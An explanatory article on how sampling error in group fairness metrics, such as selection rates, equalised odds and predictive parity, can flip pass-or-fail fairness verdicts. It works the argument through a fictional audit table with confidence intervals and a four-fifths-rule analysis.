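# Sampling Error in Group Fairness Metrics and the Reversal of Fairness Verdicts by Small Data Changes

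## Group fairness metrics and the counts they are computed from

A group fairness metric is a number that measures how differently a decision rule treats two or more groups of people. The rule can be a machine-learning model, a scoring sheet or a human procedure, and the decision can be a job interview, a loan or a label such as "high risk". Auditors compute these metrics to judge whether a rule disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or other protected category. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the newsroom tested the score for bias.

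Auditors usually report a fairness metric as a single number and compare it with a fixed threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice "statistically brittle", because the number comes from a limited set of records and a different set would have produced a different number. The verdict can therefore be wrong in either direction. If an unfair rule is judged fair, people remain subject to a rule that treats their group worse. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that a mistaken high-risk label can directly harm a defendant. When a fair rule is judged unfair, its developer or the employer using it is wrongly accused of discrimination and may feel pushed to rebuild a rule that was working.

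### The two-by-two table

Suppose a rule flags some people, and some people later have a particular outcome, such as reoffending or defaulting on a loan. Each person then falls into one of four categories. True positives (TP) were flagged and had the outcome, while false positives (FP) were flagged but did not have it. False negatives (FN) were not flagged but had the outcome, and true negatives (TN) were not flagged and did not have it.

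"Positive" here means only that the rule flagged someone, which is good news in hiring but bad news in bail decisions. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that this switch inverts the meaning of false positives and false negatives and often confuses readers.

The audit below is fictional, with 1,000 people in group A and 100 in group B. Every rate that follows is calculated from its counts.

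| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with the outcome | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Group A, without the outcome | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Group A, everyone | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Group B, with the outcome | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Group B, without the outcome | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Group B, everyone | 46 | 54 | 100 |

Each group's table gives six rates. The selection rate is the share of the whole group that is flagged, meaning that it receives the positive decision. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome who are flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of them who are not. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who turn out not to have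 it. The gap in any of these rates is the difference between the two groups' values, in percentage points.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 400/1,000 = 40.0% | 46/100 = 46.0% | +6.0 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 280/400 = 70.0% | 28/40 = 70.0% | 0 |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 120/400 = 30.0% | 12/40 = 30.0% | 0 |
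| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 120/600 = 20.0% | 18/60 = 30.0% | +10.0 |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 280/400 = 70.0% | 28/46 = 60.9% | −9.1 |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 480/600 = 80.0% | 42/54 = 77.8% | −2.2 |

The effective denominator, the number of people a rate is computed from, matters as much as the percentage. In group B it is 100 for the selection rate, 40 for the true positive and false negative rates, 60 for the false positive rate, 46 for the PPV and 54 for the NPV. In group A the true positive rate and the PPV both have a denominator of 400, but this is a coincidence, since the 400 people with the outcome and the 400 flagged people are different sets with 280 members in common. Reference tables such as the one in *Parity Measures* group the standard measures by whether the denominator is the total population, the predicted condition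 or the actual condition.

An audit that reports "100 people in group B" therefore computes that group's true positive rate from 40 of them. One more flagged person among the 60 without the outcome would raise group B's false positive rate by 1.7 percentage points, while the same change in group A would raise its rate by 0.17. Real audits also compute rates from small counts. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of the reproducibility of fairness audits, compares error rates only for groups with at least 100 test records, including at least 30 positive and 30 negative. Even so, one of its comparisons of true positive rates by race, on hospital data about diabetes, uses 43 readmitted encounters in one group and 31 in another, which came from only 38 and 24 patients.

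### Three kinds of parity

Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given":

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

The outcome plays no part in this formula, so a rule can meet it while choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised that objection, along with another: if the outcome really is more common in one group, a perfect predictor violates demographic parity. They proposed equalised odds instead, which demands equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

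P(flagged | outcome, group A) = P(flagged | outcome, group B)

P(flagged | no outcome, group A) = P(flagged | no outcome, group B)

A perfect predictor always satisfies both equations, since it flags everyone with the outcome and nobody without it. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only the first equation.

Predictive parity turns the condition around and requires that a flag carry the same meaning in each group:

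P(outcome | flagged, group A) = P(outcome | flagged, group B)

Chouldechova defines predictive parity as equal positive predictive values across groups. Some writers also require equal negative predictive values. *Classification*, for example, requires both and calls the criterion "sufficiency".

The fictional audit misses demographic parity by 6 points and predictive parity by 9.1. It also misses equalised odds, because the false positive rates differ by 10 points, although the true positive rates are identical. All of these gaps come from six extra false positives in group B. If the rule had flagged 12 people without the outcome in group B instead of 18, every count in group B would be exactly one-tenth of the count in group A, and every gap in the table would be zero.

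Chouldechova gives the equation that ties the rates together. Writing p for the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, it is

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Group B has p = 0.4, PPV = 28/46 and FNR = 0.3, which gives 0.667 × 0.643 × 0.7 = 0.30, as in the table. The base rate and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, so the gap in PPV and the gap in false positive rates have to appear together. Where base rates differ, the equation has a harsher consequence: a rule with equal PPVs cannot also have equal false positive and equal false negative rates. A rule can then fail one criterion because it meets another, and no amount of extra data will change that.

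The open-source toolkit Fairlearn reduces each of these comparisons to a single number. According to its *Common fairness metrics* documentation, it reports demographic parity as the highest selection rate minus the lowest, or as the lowest divided by the highest. For equalised odds, it returns the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, which for the fictional audit is 0.10. The documentation's code example has 18 records in three groups and produces an equalised odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible score. A count of the records shows that this score arises because one group had two people without the outcome, both flagged, and another had only one, who was not flagged. The example is only a demonstration of the code, but the function would return the same 1.0 for three groups of a million people each with the same rates, because its output omits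 the denominators.

### Estimates and population values

The parity formulas contain probabilities, while an audit supplies counts. With two groups, a yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no outcome, there are eight quantities to estimate, one for each inner cell of the audit table. Hardt and colleagues acknowledged the difference but ignored the effect of finite samples, reasoning that samples give very accurate estimates when groups and outcomes are "reasonably well balanced". *Classification* also works with whole populations and leaves estimation to other texts. This approach is sensible for working out what fairness should mean, but much less safe for reading an actual audit. Group B is a tenth the size of group A, so the audit does not meet the balance condition that Hardt and colleagues set.

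The population value of a metric is its value over everyone, or every future case, that the claim is about. The value computed from the available records is an estimate of it. Ferrara and colleagues write SP(S) for the true difference in selection rates between a subgroup S and everyone else, and SPₙ(S) for the difference an auditor computes from n records. If an auditor wants to describe only the 1,100 people in the table, the 6-point gap in selection rates is the true value and nothing needs to be estimated. Few audits are that limited, because auditors usually want to know how the rule will treat future applicants or defendants.

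Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the population value that arises because the auditor saw only some of the cases. If the rule flags exactly 30% of the people in group B's population who do not have the outcome, samples of 60 such people will contain 18 flags on average, but one sample could easily contain 15 (25%) and the next 21 (35%). The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. It does not include errors caused by mistaken outcome records or by a sample that leaves out part of the population, and a larger sample of the same kind will repeat those errors.

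A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The procedure for a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the population value in 95% of repeated samples. For the fictional gap in selection rates, the usual large-sample formula gives a range from about −4 to +16 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% applies to such intervals over the long run, not to any single one. They add that it holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation hold, including random sampling.

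A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a given hypothesis, and every other assumption of the calculation, were true. In fairness audits, the hypothesis is usually that the population disparity is zero. For the 6-point gap, the p-value is about 0.25. If the rule flagged both populations at the same rate, roughly one in four audits of this size would still show a gap of at least 6 points in either direction.

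A p-value of 0.25 does not mean there is a 25% chance that the rule is fair, though this is a common misreading. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misreadings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training. A large p-value is not evidence of fairness either. Greenland and colleagues explain that it shows only that the data would not be unusual under the hypothesis, and that the same data may fit many other hypotheses just as well. Here a population gap of 12 points fits the data exactly as well as a gap of zero, because each is 6 points from the estimate.

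### From a number to a verdict

Auditors can use several rules to turn a metric into a verdict of pass or fail. The simplest is a tolerance, which is the largest gap the auditor will accept. *Same Model, Different People* uses a tolerance of 0.05. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) treats a gap in selection rates below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, but describes that figure as a research convention that is not legally binding in the areas it studies. The fictional rule has a gap of 0.06, so it fails the first tolerance and passes the second.

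Other auditors use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, with 0.8 as the lowest acceptable value. The cut-off comes from US federal employment law, where its role is narrower than its popularity elsewhere suggests. The fictional audit gives 40/46 = 0.87, a pass. The ratio doesn't show which group is worse off. If a flag means a penalty, the harm falls on group B, the most-selected group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* handles this by fixing in advance which group's rate is the numerator. A ratio below 0.8 is then bad for minority applicants when the model predicts that they will pass the bar exam, and a ratio above 1.0 is bad for them when it predicts that they will default on a loan.

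A significance test puts the cut-off on the p-value. Ferrara and colleagues count a rule as violating parity when the test rejects the hypothesis of zero disparity, usually at a significance level of 0.05. This level is a probability, unrelated to a 5-point tolerance. They argue that the threshold is no longer arbitrary, because the gap needed for rejection adjusts to the size of the group. That adjustment is a real gain, but somebody still has to choose the significance level, and the case for 0.05 is thin. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar recount the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journals use it, and that people use it because colleges taught it to them. The fictional rule has a p-value of 0.25, so it passes this test too.

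Many existing methods test against a benchmark of exactly zero disparity, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) observes, although an auditor may regard a small disparity as acceptable. That paper instead fixes a tolerance ε₀ beforehand and tests whether the disparity in the adverse direction exceeds it. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so a rule passes only when the data exclude a gap as large as the tolerance. At a 5-point tolerance, the fictional audit establishes neither a violation nor that the gap is small enough. *Same Model, Different People* marks any verdict whose interval contains the cut-off as one that sampling alone leaves unsettled. The audit's fail at the 5-point tolerance would be marked this way, because its interval runs from −4 to +16 points.

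## How large the sampling error of each metric is

The 10-point gap in false positive rates in the fictional audit has a 95% interval of about −2 to +22 points. The short calculation that produces this interval works for every rate in the audit table. All figures for the fictional audit in this section are calculated from its counts.

### The standard error of a rate and of a gap

Suppose a rule flags a share p of some population. Give each person a score of 1 if the rule flags them and 0 if it does not. The average score is p, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p). An audit draws n people independently and averages their scores. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the total score has variance n × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

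SE(rate) = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here n is the effective denominator, and because p is unknown, auditors use the observed rate instead. For the false positive rate, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 600) = 1.6 points in group A and √(0.3 × 0.7 / 60) = 5.9 points in group B.

The sampling errors of two separately drawn groups are unrelated, so their variances add, even though a gap subtracts one rate from the other:

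SE(gap) = √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

The false positive gap therefore has a standard error of 6.1 points. In large samples, by the central limit theorem, the sampling error roughly follows a normal distribution, so about 95% of its values lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 10 ± 12 points, known as a Wald interval. *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (Gottard, Verrina and Giordano, 2024) gives the same formula for a gap in selection rates and uses it while building a decision tree, penalising a split only if the interval excludes zero.

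| Metric | Denominators (A; B) | Gap (B minus A) | SE in A | SE in B | SE of gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 1,000; 100 | +6.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | −4.2 to +16.2 |
| True positive rate | 400; 40 | 0 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 7.6 | −14.9 to +14.9 |
| False positive rate | 600; 60 | +10.0 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 6.1 | −2.0 to +22.0 |
| Positive predictive value | 400; 46 | −9.1 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 7.6 | −23.9 to +5.7 |
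| Negative predictive value | 600; 54 | −2.2 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 | −13.8 to +9.3 |

All five intervals contain zero, so none of the gaps is enough to show that the rule treats the two populations differently. The intervals don't show equal treatment either. The clearest example is the true positive rate, which is exactly 70% in both samples and so satisfies equal opportunity, but the data are also compatible with a rule that catches 70% of the people with the outcome in group A's population and only 56% in group B's. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, notes more generally that a sample bias of zero does not guarantee a population bias of zero.

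### The smaller denominator dominates

In the false positive gap, group A contributes 0.00027 to the variance and group B contributes 0.0035. About 93% of the variance therefore comes from the 60 people in group B without the outcome, so the audit's total of 1,100 records is a poor guide to its precision. Adding an unlimited number of people to group A would narrow the interval only from ±12.0 to ±11.6 points, while adding another 100 people to group B, 60 of them without the outcome, would narrow it to ±8.8.

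*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), a theoretical analysis of how much data an auditor needs, therefore measures sample size by the number of records in the smaller group. Its bound on that number grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept. The standard error formula gives the same relationship because it divides by the square root of n, so halving the error takes four times the data. An auditor would need about 8,900 people from group A and 890 from group B to shrink the interval for the true positive gap from ±15 points to ±5 while keeping the groups in proportion.

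An auditor who can choose whom to sample can reduce the error without enlarging the sample. With 550 people from each group and the same base rates, the fictional audit's margin of error for the false positive gap would be ±6.6 points instead of ±12.0. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best split makes each group's sample size proportional to the metric's standard deviation in that group. Here that would mean about 513 people from A and 587 from B, a negligible improvement on an even split.

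Sampling more heavily by outcome is riskier. An auditor with too few people who have the outcome might deliberately sample more of them. This would not bias the true and false positive rates, since each conditions on the outcome, but it would distort predictive values. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* (Ying, Maguire and colleagues, 2020), a guide for eye researchers, warns against computing predictive values directly from such a sample, because they depend on how common the condition is in the population.

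### Why equalised odds and predictive parity are noisier

Demographic parity uses everyone in each group, while the other two criteria divide each group first. If a group has n people and a base rate of b, the standard error of its true positive rate (TPR) is

SE(TPR) = √[TPR(1 − TPR) / (n × b)]

The false positive rate uses 1 − b in place of b, and the positive predictive value uses the selection rate. When the outcome is rare, few records count toward the true positive rate, so its sampling error is much larger. In the hospital data used by *Same Model, Different People*, 11.6% of test records end in readmission within 30 days, and the rule flags roughly the riskiest 10%. At those rates, a group of 500 records would supply about 58 for its true positive rate and about 50 for its positive predictive value.

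Singh and colleagues calculated how many records an auditor would need to detect disparities between white people and Black or African American people in a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the disparity they had observed, the auditor would need about 855 records for demographic parity and 1,379 for the true positive rate. The true positive rate requires more records even though its gap is larger, at 11 percentage points compared with 9 for demographic parity. Auditors can also often collect more data on selection rates, because measuring them doesn't require outcome records.

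The standard error depends on p(1 − p) as well as the denominator, so a metric with a smaller denominator can have a smaller error. p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A false positive rate of 5% measured on 600 people has a standard error of 0.9 points, less than the 1.5 points for a 40% selection rate measured on 1,000. Equalised odds is harder to audit because it requires two gaps to be zero at once. The auditor has to estimate both, and the noisier estimate limits what the audit can establish.

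### Ratios

The impact ratio needs a different formula because its numerator and denominator both vary from sample to sample. The usual tool is the delta method, which replaces a curved function with its tangent line near the estimate and then reads off the variance. Applied to R = p_A / p_B, it gives

SE(R) ≈ R × √[(1 − p_A)/(n_A p_A) + (1 − p_B)/(n_B p_B)]

The fictional audit has an impact ratio of 0.87 with a standard error of 0.10, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 1.07. Because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, many statisticians would compute the interval for the logarithm of the ratio and convert back, which gives 0.69 to 1.09. Both intervals include perfect parity and values well below the 0.8 cut-off.

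Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, proved the large-sample result behind this formula. They write the estimated ratio T_n in terms of four averages over the n records: the share in each group, and the share both in each group and flagged. The central limit theorem makes these four averages jointly normal. The delta method then carries the result over to the ratio:

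√n (T_n − R) / σ → N(0, 1)

Here, R is the population ratio, N(0, 1) is the standard normal distribution, and σ combines the variances and covariances of the four averages. Multiplying out σ/√n gives the standard error above. Ferrara and colleagues later proved the corresponding result for the gap in selection rates.

On a German credit data set, Besse and colleagues found a ratio of 0.77 by applicants' origin, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87. The ratio is below the 0.8 cut-off, but not significantly, so they conclude that the data cannot show discrimination. This conclusion is right about the cut-off but too generous overall, because the interval also lies entirely below 1. The data are hard to reconcile with equal rates, though they don't settle whether the disparity is larger than the cut-off allows.

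Their data set on American incomes has nearly 30,000 records and leaves no such doubt. The share of women with high incomes is 0.36 times the share of men, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.39. They also compared two models trained on it. The ratio by sex was 0.25 with sex and origin as inputs and 0.27 without them, and the intervals overlapped, so they reported no significant change. Checking for overlap can miss a real difference here, because when two models score the same people, much of the sampling error is common to both and cancels in the difference between them.

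Ratios become very unstable when flags are rare, because each term under the root is then close to 1 divided by the number of people flagged, however large the group is. If a rule flags 20 people in each of two huge groups of similar size, the ratio is about 1, but the interval calculated on the logarithmic scale and converted back to a ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.86.

### When the normal formula breaks down

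The Wald interval relies on a large sample and can give absurd results when counts are small. Suppose a third group has 12 people who did not have the outcome. If the rule flags none of them, the observed false positive rate is 0, the standard error is also 0, and the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that there is no sampling error. If the rule flags one of them, the interval runs from −7% to 24%.

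Even intervals that look sensible can be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They studied language model test scores, but the same mathematics applies to flags because both are binary outcomes: an answer is right or wrong, and a record is flagged or not. They drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated data sets from them and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 records, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

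The Wilson interval repairs much of this with a small change. Instead of putting the observed rate into the standard error, it tries every possible p and keeps those that satisfy

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

The 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 24% for 0 flags out of 12, and 1.5% to 35% for 1 out of 12. The Clopper–Pearson interval is usually called exact because it uses binomial probabilities without a normal approximation. It contains every rate p for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one and the probability of a count at least as low are both at least 2.5%. For 0 out of 12, it runs from 0% to 26%. It covers the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

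Ying and colleagues suggest abandoning the normal formula when n × p(1 − p) falls below 5. The value for group B's true positive rate is 8.4, so the formula should be tolerable there. Combining the two groups' Wilson intervals gives a true positive rate gap between −16.0 and +12.8 points, compared with a margin of ±14.9 points from the normal formula. This shifts the interval slightly but doesn't change the conclusion.

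Ethayarajh uses the more cautious Bernstein bound, an inequality that holds at every sample size. He considers a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. He calculates that it would take 11,903 examples to call this system biased with 95% confidence, 3.8 times as many as the largest data set then available for the purpose contained. Much of that number comes from requiring the bound to hold at every sample size and from assuming the largest possible variance. With two equal groups and accuracy near 50%, where the Wald interval is widest, the normal formula requires about 1,537 examples. His warning about tiny data sets is sound, but the claim that existing ones can detect only the most egregious bias depends heavily on the choice of bound.

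### The few values a small group can show

A rate measured on five people can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Suppose the rule has a true positive rate of 70% in two populations, and the auditor knows the first group's rate precisely but has only five people with the outcome from the second. The audit will show a gap of at least 10 points, although the population gap is zero. Adding a few people can lower the chance of measuring a gap within 5 points. That chance is 32% with six people and 27% with ten, when 70% is the only possible measured rate that is close enough.

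Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, call this behaviour jaggedness and study it across a wide range of metrics. They first count the ways a group of n people can fill the four cells of an audit table. There are (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6, which is 286 for ten people and 176,851 for a hundred. When few tables are possible, extreme scores make up a larger part of the range, and adding one person can shift the whole distribution of scores. Two groups of different sizes can therefore have different score distributions even when the rule works identically in both.

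The true positive rate is undefined if nobody in the group has the outcome, which happens 35% of the time in a group of ten with a base rate of 10%, whereas the selection rate is defined for any group with at least one member. Software that drops undefined cases or replaces them with zero can mislead the auditor.

Briscoe and colleagues use "sample-size-induced bias" to mean that the spread of the scores and the set of values they can take change with group size. This isn't bias in the usual statistical sense, because the average selection rate over repeated samples equals the population rate at any group size. The p(1 − p)/n formula already describes the spread, so their paper mainly adds evidence of how poorly a smooth curve fits the scores of groups with fewer than about 50 people.

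Briscoe and colleagues offer two remedies. One, the MATCH test, measures how unusual the small group's score would be if the group behaved like a larger reference group. For a selection rate, the test uses a binomial distribution with the small group's size and the reference group's rate. For a true positive rate, the number of people with the outcome is also random, so the test calculates the probability of a score no higher than the observed one for each possible denominator and averages the results. In the fictional audit, group B's selection rate of 46% is at about the 91st percentile of the rates expected for 100 people selected at group A's rate of 40%. The test treats the reference rate as exact, which is reasonable for a reference group of 1,000 but less so for one of 100. Briscoe and colleagues leave that uncertainty for future work.

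The other remedy, cross-prior smoothing, changes the estimate itself. It mixes the small group's table with a number λ of imaginary records that follow the reference group's proportions. Each cell's smoothed share is

(count + λ × reference share) / (n + λ)

Briscoe and colleagues tested the smoothing method on COMPAS data and census income data. They drew samples of 5 to 150 people from each of ten groups, a million times at each size, and compared the results with the full group's score. Smoothing reduced the mean squared error in every experiment for all 15 metrics they tested. The older method of adding one to every cell was inconsistent and sometimes did worse than no smoothing. They recommend a λ of 5, 10 or 20 and a reference group of at least 100.

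The method is less suitable for a fairness audit than these results suggest, because a lower average error in each group's score does not guarantee a fair estimate of the gap between groups. Smoothing pulls the small group towards the reference group, which shrinks the difference the audit is trying to measure. With λ = 20, group B's selection rate in the fictional audit moves from 46% to 45%, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 5. The rule would now just pass a 5-point tolerance that it failed before, with no new evidence. In a group of ten, the same λ would remove two-thirds of any gap in selection rates. Briscoe and colleagues give the formula for this pull, λ/(n + λ) times the difference between the two groups' shares, yet they also write that smoothing does not compromise the assessment of bias.

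### What the records are a sample of

A developer might object that if the 1,100 people in the fictional audit are everyone the rule has ever scored, the audit has no sampling error because there was no sampling.

The objection is correct when the audit is used only to describe those 1,100 people. When a sample contains n of the N people in a population, survey statisticians multiply the variance by 1 − n/N, the finite-population correction. If the audit covers everyone, n equals N and the variance is zero.

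Most audits make a larger claim, such as "this rule is more likely to flag innocent members of group B" or "it will treat next year's applicants unequally". The relevant population then includes people whom the rule has not yet scored, so those 1,100 people are a small part of it and the correction has almost no effect. Singh and colleagues leave it out of their formulas because they treat the sample as negligible next to the population. The six extra false positives in group B could reflect how the rule works or which 60 people happened to come along that year, and a complete record of the year cannot distinguish between these explanations.

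The objection is partly right, because past cases are not a random sample of future ones. Applicants, policies and the rule's users all change. A standard error covers only the variation expected if new cases keep coming from the same source, so it is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. An auditor who expects the population to shift has reason to be less confident than the interval suggests.

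The choice of population can also change the estimate itself. The employment data in *Same Model, Different People* come from a census survey in which each record has a weight for the number of people it represents. In one audit by sex, the equalised odds gap was 5.2 points when every record counted equally, which fails a 5-point tolerance, and 3.5 points with the weights, which passes. Both calculations are correct, the first for the set of test records and the second for the population of California. Across the study's census data, weighting changed 4 of 96 verdicts.

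Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population before calculating anything and, if they sampled a different population, to limit their conclusions to that one. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) recommends including the same information in the final report, along with how the auditor obtained the outcome records and the number of people with each outcome in each group.

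### Several records from one person

The formulas above assume that records are independent. In many data sets they are not, because the same patient, defendant or borrower appears more than once. A rule that misclassifies someone once is likely to make a similar mistake on that person's other records, so a repeat record adds less information than a record from a new person. An auditor who treats repeat records as independent gets an interval that is too narrow.

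The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models, gives as

DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of records per person, and ρ is the correlation between records from the same person. The design effect multiplies the variance. If each person in the fictional audit had contributed two records, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect would be 1.5, and the interval for the false positive gap would widen from ±12.0 to ±14.7 points. Group B's 60 records would give the same precision as 40 independent records.

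Auditors can also estimate the adjustment from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that starts with the ordinary variance and adds the products of the errors for every pair of records in the same cluster, where a cluster is all the records from one person or other source. If those errors are unrelated, the products cancel on average, leaving the ordinary standard error. If the records in each cluster are perfect copies, each cluster counts as a single observation.

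The size of the correction for pairing varies. It was small in Ying and colleagues' study of a remote screening test on both eyes of 100 infants. The 95% interval for the true positive rate was 22.4 percentage points wide when they treated the 200 eyes as independent, and 23.2 and 23.9 points wide with two methods that allowed for the pairing. Discarding one eye per infant would have given intervals more than 30 points wide.

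The diabetes data in *Same Model, Different People* show a larger effect. The test set has 19,938 hospital encounters from 13,998 patients, 3,266 of whom appear more than once. Grouping the encounters by patient raised the p-value for one true positive gap from 0.0025 to 0.014, which corresponds to a standard error nearly a quarter larger. The gap is still significant at the 0.05 level, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

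The choice of cluster depends on the population the claim is about. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the deciding factor in a sample survey is whether the population contains clusters that the sample missed, and that correlation between records is not enough. The diabetes records come from 130 US hospitals. If the claim concerns future patients at those hospitals, the auditor should group records by patient. If it concerns hospitals across the country, the auditor should group them by hospital, because the 130 hospitals are then the sample.

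The clustered formula is less reliable for small groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, and the formula tends to underestimate the error when there are fewer. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found in simulations that neither the ordinary nor the clustered formula gave reliable intervals in small data sets. In the diabetes data, the true positive comparison by race has only 38 patients in one group and 24 in the other, so both groups are below the minimum.

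## How pass-or-fail cut-offs produce false alarms and missed disparities

An auditor who has to pass or fail a rule usually compares one estimate with one cut-off and ignores the interval around the estimate, so sampling error can make the verdict wrong. The auditor raises a false alarm by judging the rule unfair when the population disparity is within the tolerance, and misses a disparity by judging the rule fair when the population disparity exceeds it.

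### The four-fifths rule on a small group

The best-known cut-off is the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of unfairness. Suppose an employer selects 30% of applicants from a comparison group so large that its rate has almost no sampling error. The employer then fails whenever the second group's observed rate is below 24%. If 20 people from the second group apply, the employer has to select at least five to pass, because 24% of 20 is 4.8.

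If the employer treats the groups alike, each of the 20 has a 30% chance of selection. Under the binomial distribution, this fair employer would still select four or fewer, and fail, 24% of the time. If the true rate in the second group is instead 21%, a ratio of 0.7, the employer would select five or more of the 20, and pass, 41% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes.

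| Applicants in second group | Selections needed to pass | False alarms (true ratio 1.0) | Missed disparities (true ratio 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 38% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 24% | 41% |
| 50 | 12 | 14% | 35% |
| 100 | 24 | 8% | 26% |
| 200 | 48 | 3% | 17% |
| 500 | 120 | 0.1% | 6% |

False alarms and missed disparities both become less likely as the group grows, but not steadily, because the number of people selected must be a whole number. Going from 20 applicants to 21 raises the number of selections needed to pass from five to six, which raises the false alarm rate from 24% to 36%.

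The false alarm rate is also higher for more selective employers. With 20 applicants from the second group and equal true selection rates, it is 13% for an employer who selects half of all applicants and 39% for one who selects a tenth.

These figures make the rule look more reliable than it is, because in a real audit both groups' rates are estimates and the benchmark is whichever estimate is higher. If two groups of 20 both have a true rate of 30%, there is a 62% chance that one group's observed rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's. With 200 people in each group, the chance is still 14%.

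More data helps least when the population ratio is close to the cut-off. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 is within the tolerance but would fail 29% of the time with 200 applicants and a known comparison rate. At a ratio of exactly 0.8, an employer would fail about half the time in any large sample. This matters less than it seems because ratios of 0.79 and 0.81 are almost the same, even though an audit labels them differently.

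The reliability of a failing verdict depends partly on how common unfair employers are, so an auditor can't read it directly from the table. Suppose 80 of 100 employers have a true ratio of 1.0 and the other 20 have a true ratio of 0.7. In audits of 20 applicants each, about 19 of the fair employers and 12 of the unfair ones would fail, so roughly six in ten failing verdicts would be wrong. With 200 applicants each, about two fair and 17 unfair employers would fail, and only one in nine failing verdicts would be wrong.

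### A significance test moves the line

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio of 0.75 fails whether it comes from 20 people or 20,000. But an employer fails a significance test at the 0.05 level when the second group's rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 30%, so the gap needed to fail shrinks as the group grows.

| Applicants in second group | Selections that fail the four-fifths rule | Selections that fail the significance test | Lowest ratio that passes the test |
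|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or fewer | 1 or fewer | 0.33 |
| 200 | 47 or fewer | 47 or fewer | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 479 or fewer | 559 or fewer | 0.93 |
| 20,000 | 4,799 or fewer | 5,872 or fewer | 0.98 |

With 200 applicants, the two methods happen to agree exactly. In smaller groups, the test is more lenient. With 20 applicants, it wrongly fails a fair employer less than 1% of the time, but 94% of the time it misses a true ratio of 0.7. With 100 applicants, it still misses that ratio 44% of the time. An employer with few applicants from a group could therefore pass year after year while selecting them at a much lower rate than everyone else.

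In very large groups the problem reverses. An employer who selects 29.3% of 20,000 people from the second group fails the test, although the gap is only 0.7 points. The test works correctly here, since a gap that size is unlikely if the true rates are equal. But it only checks whether the population gap is zero, and with enough records it will detect almost any difference, however trivial.

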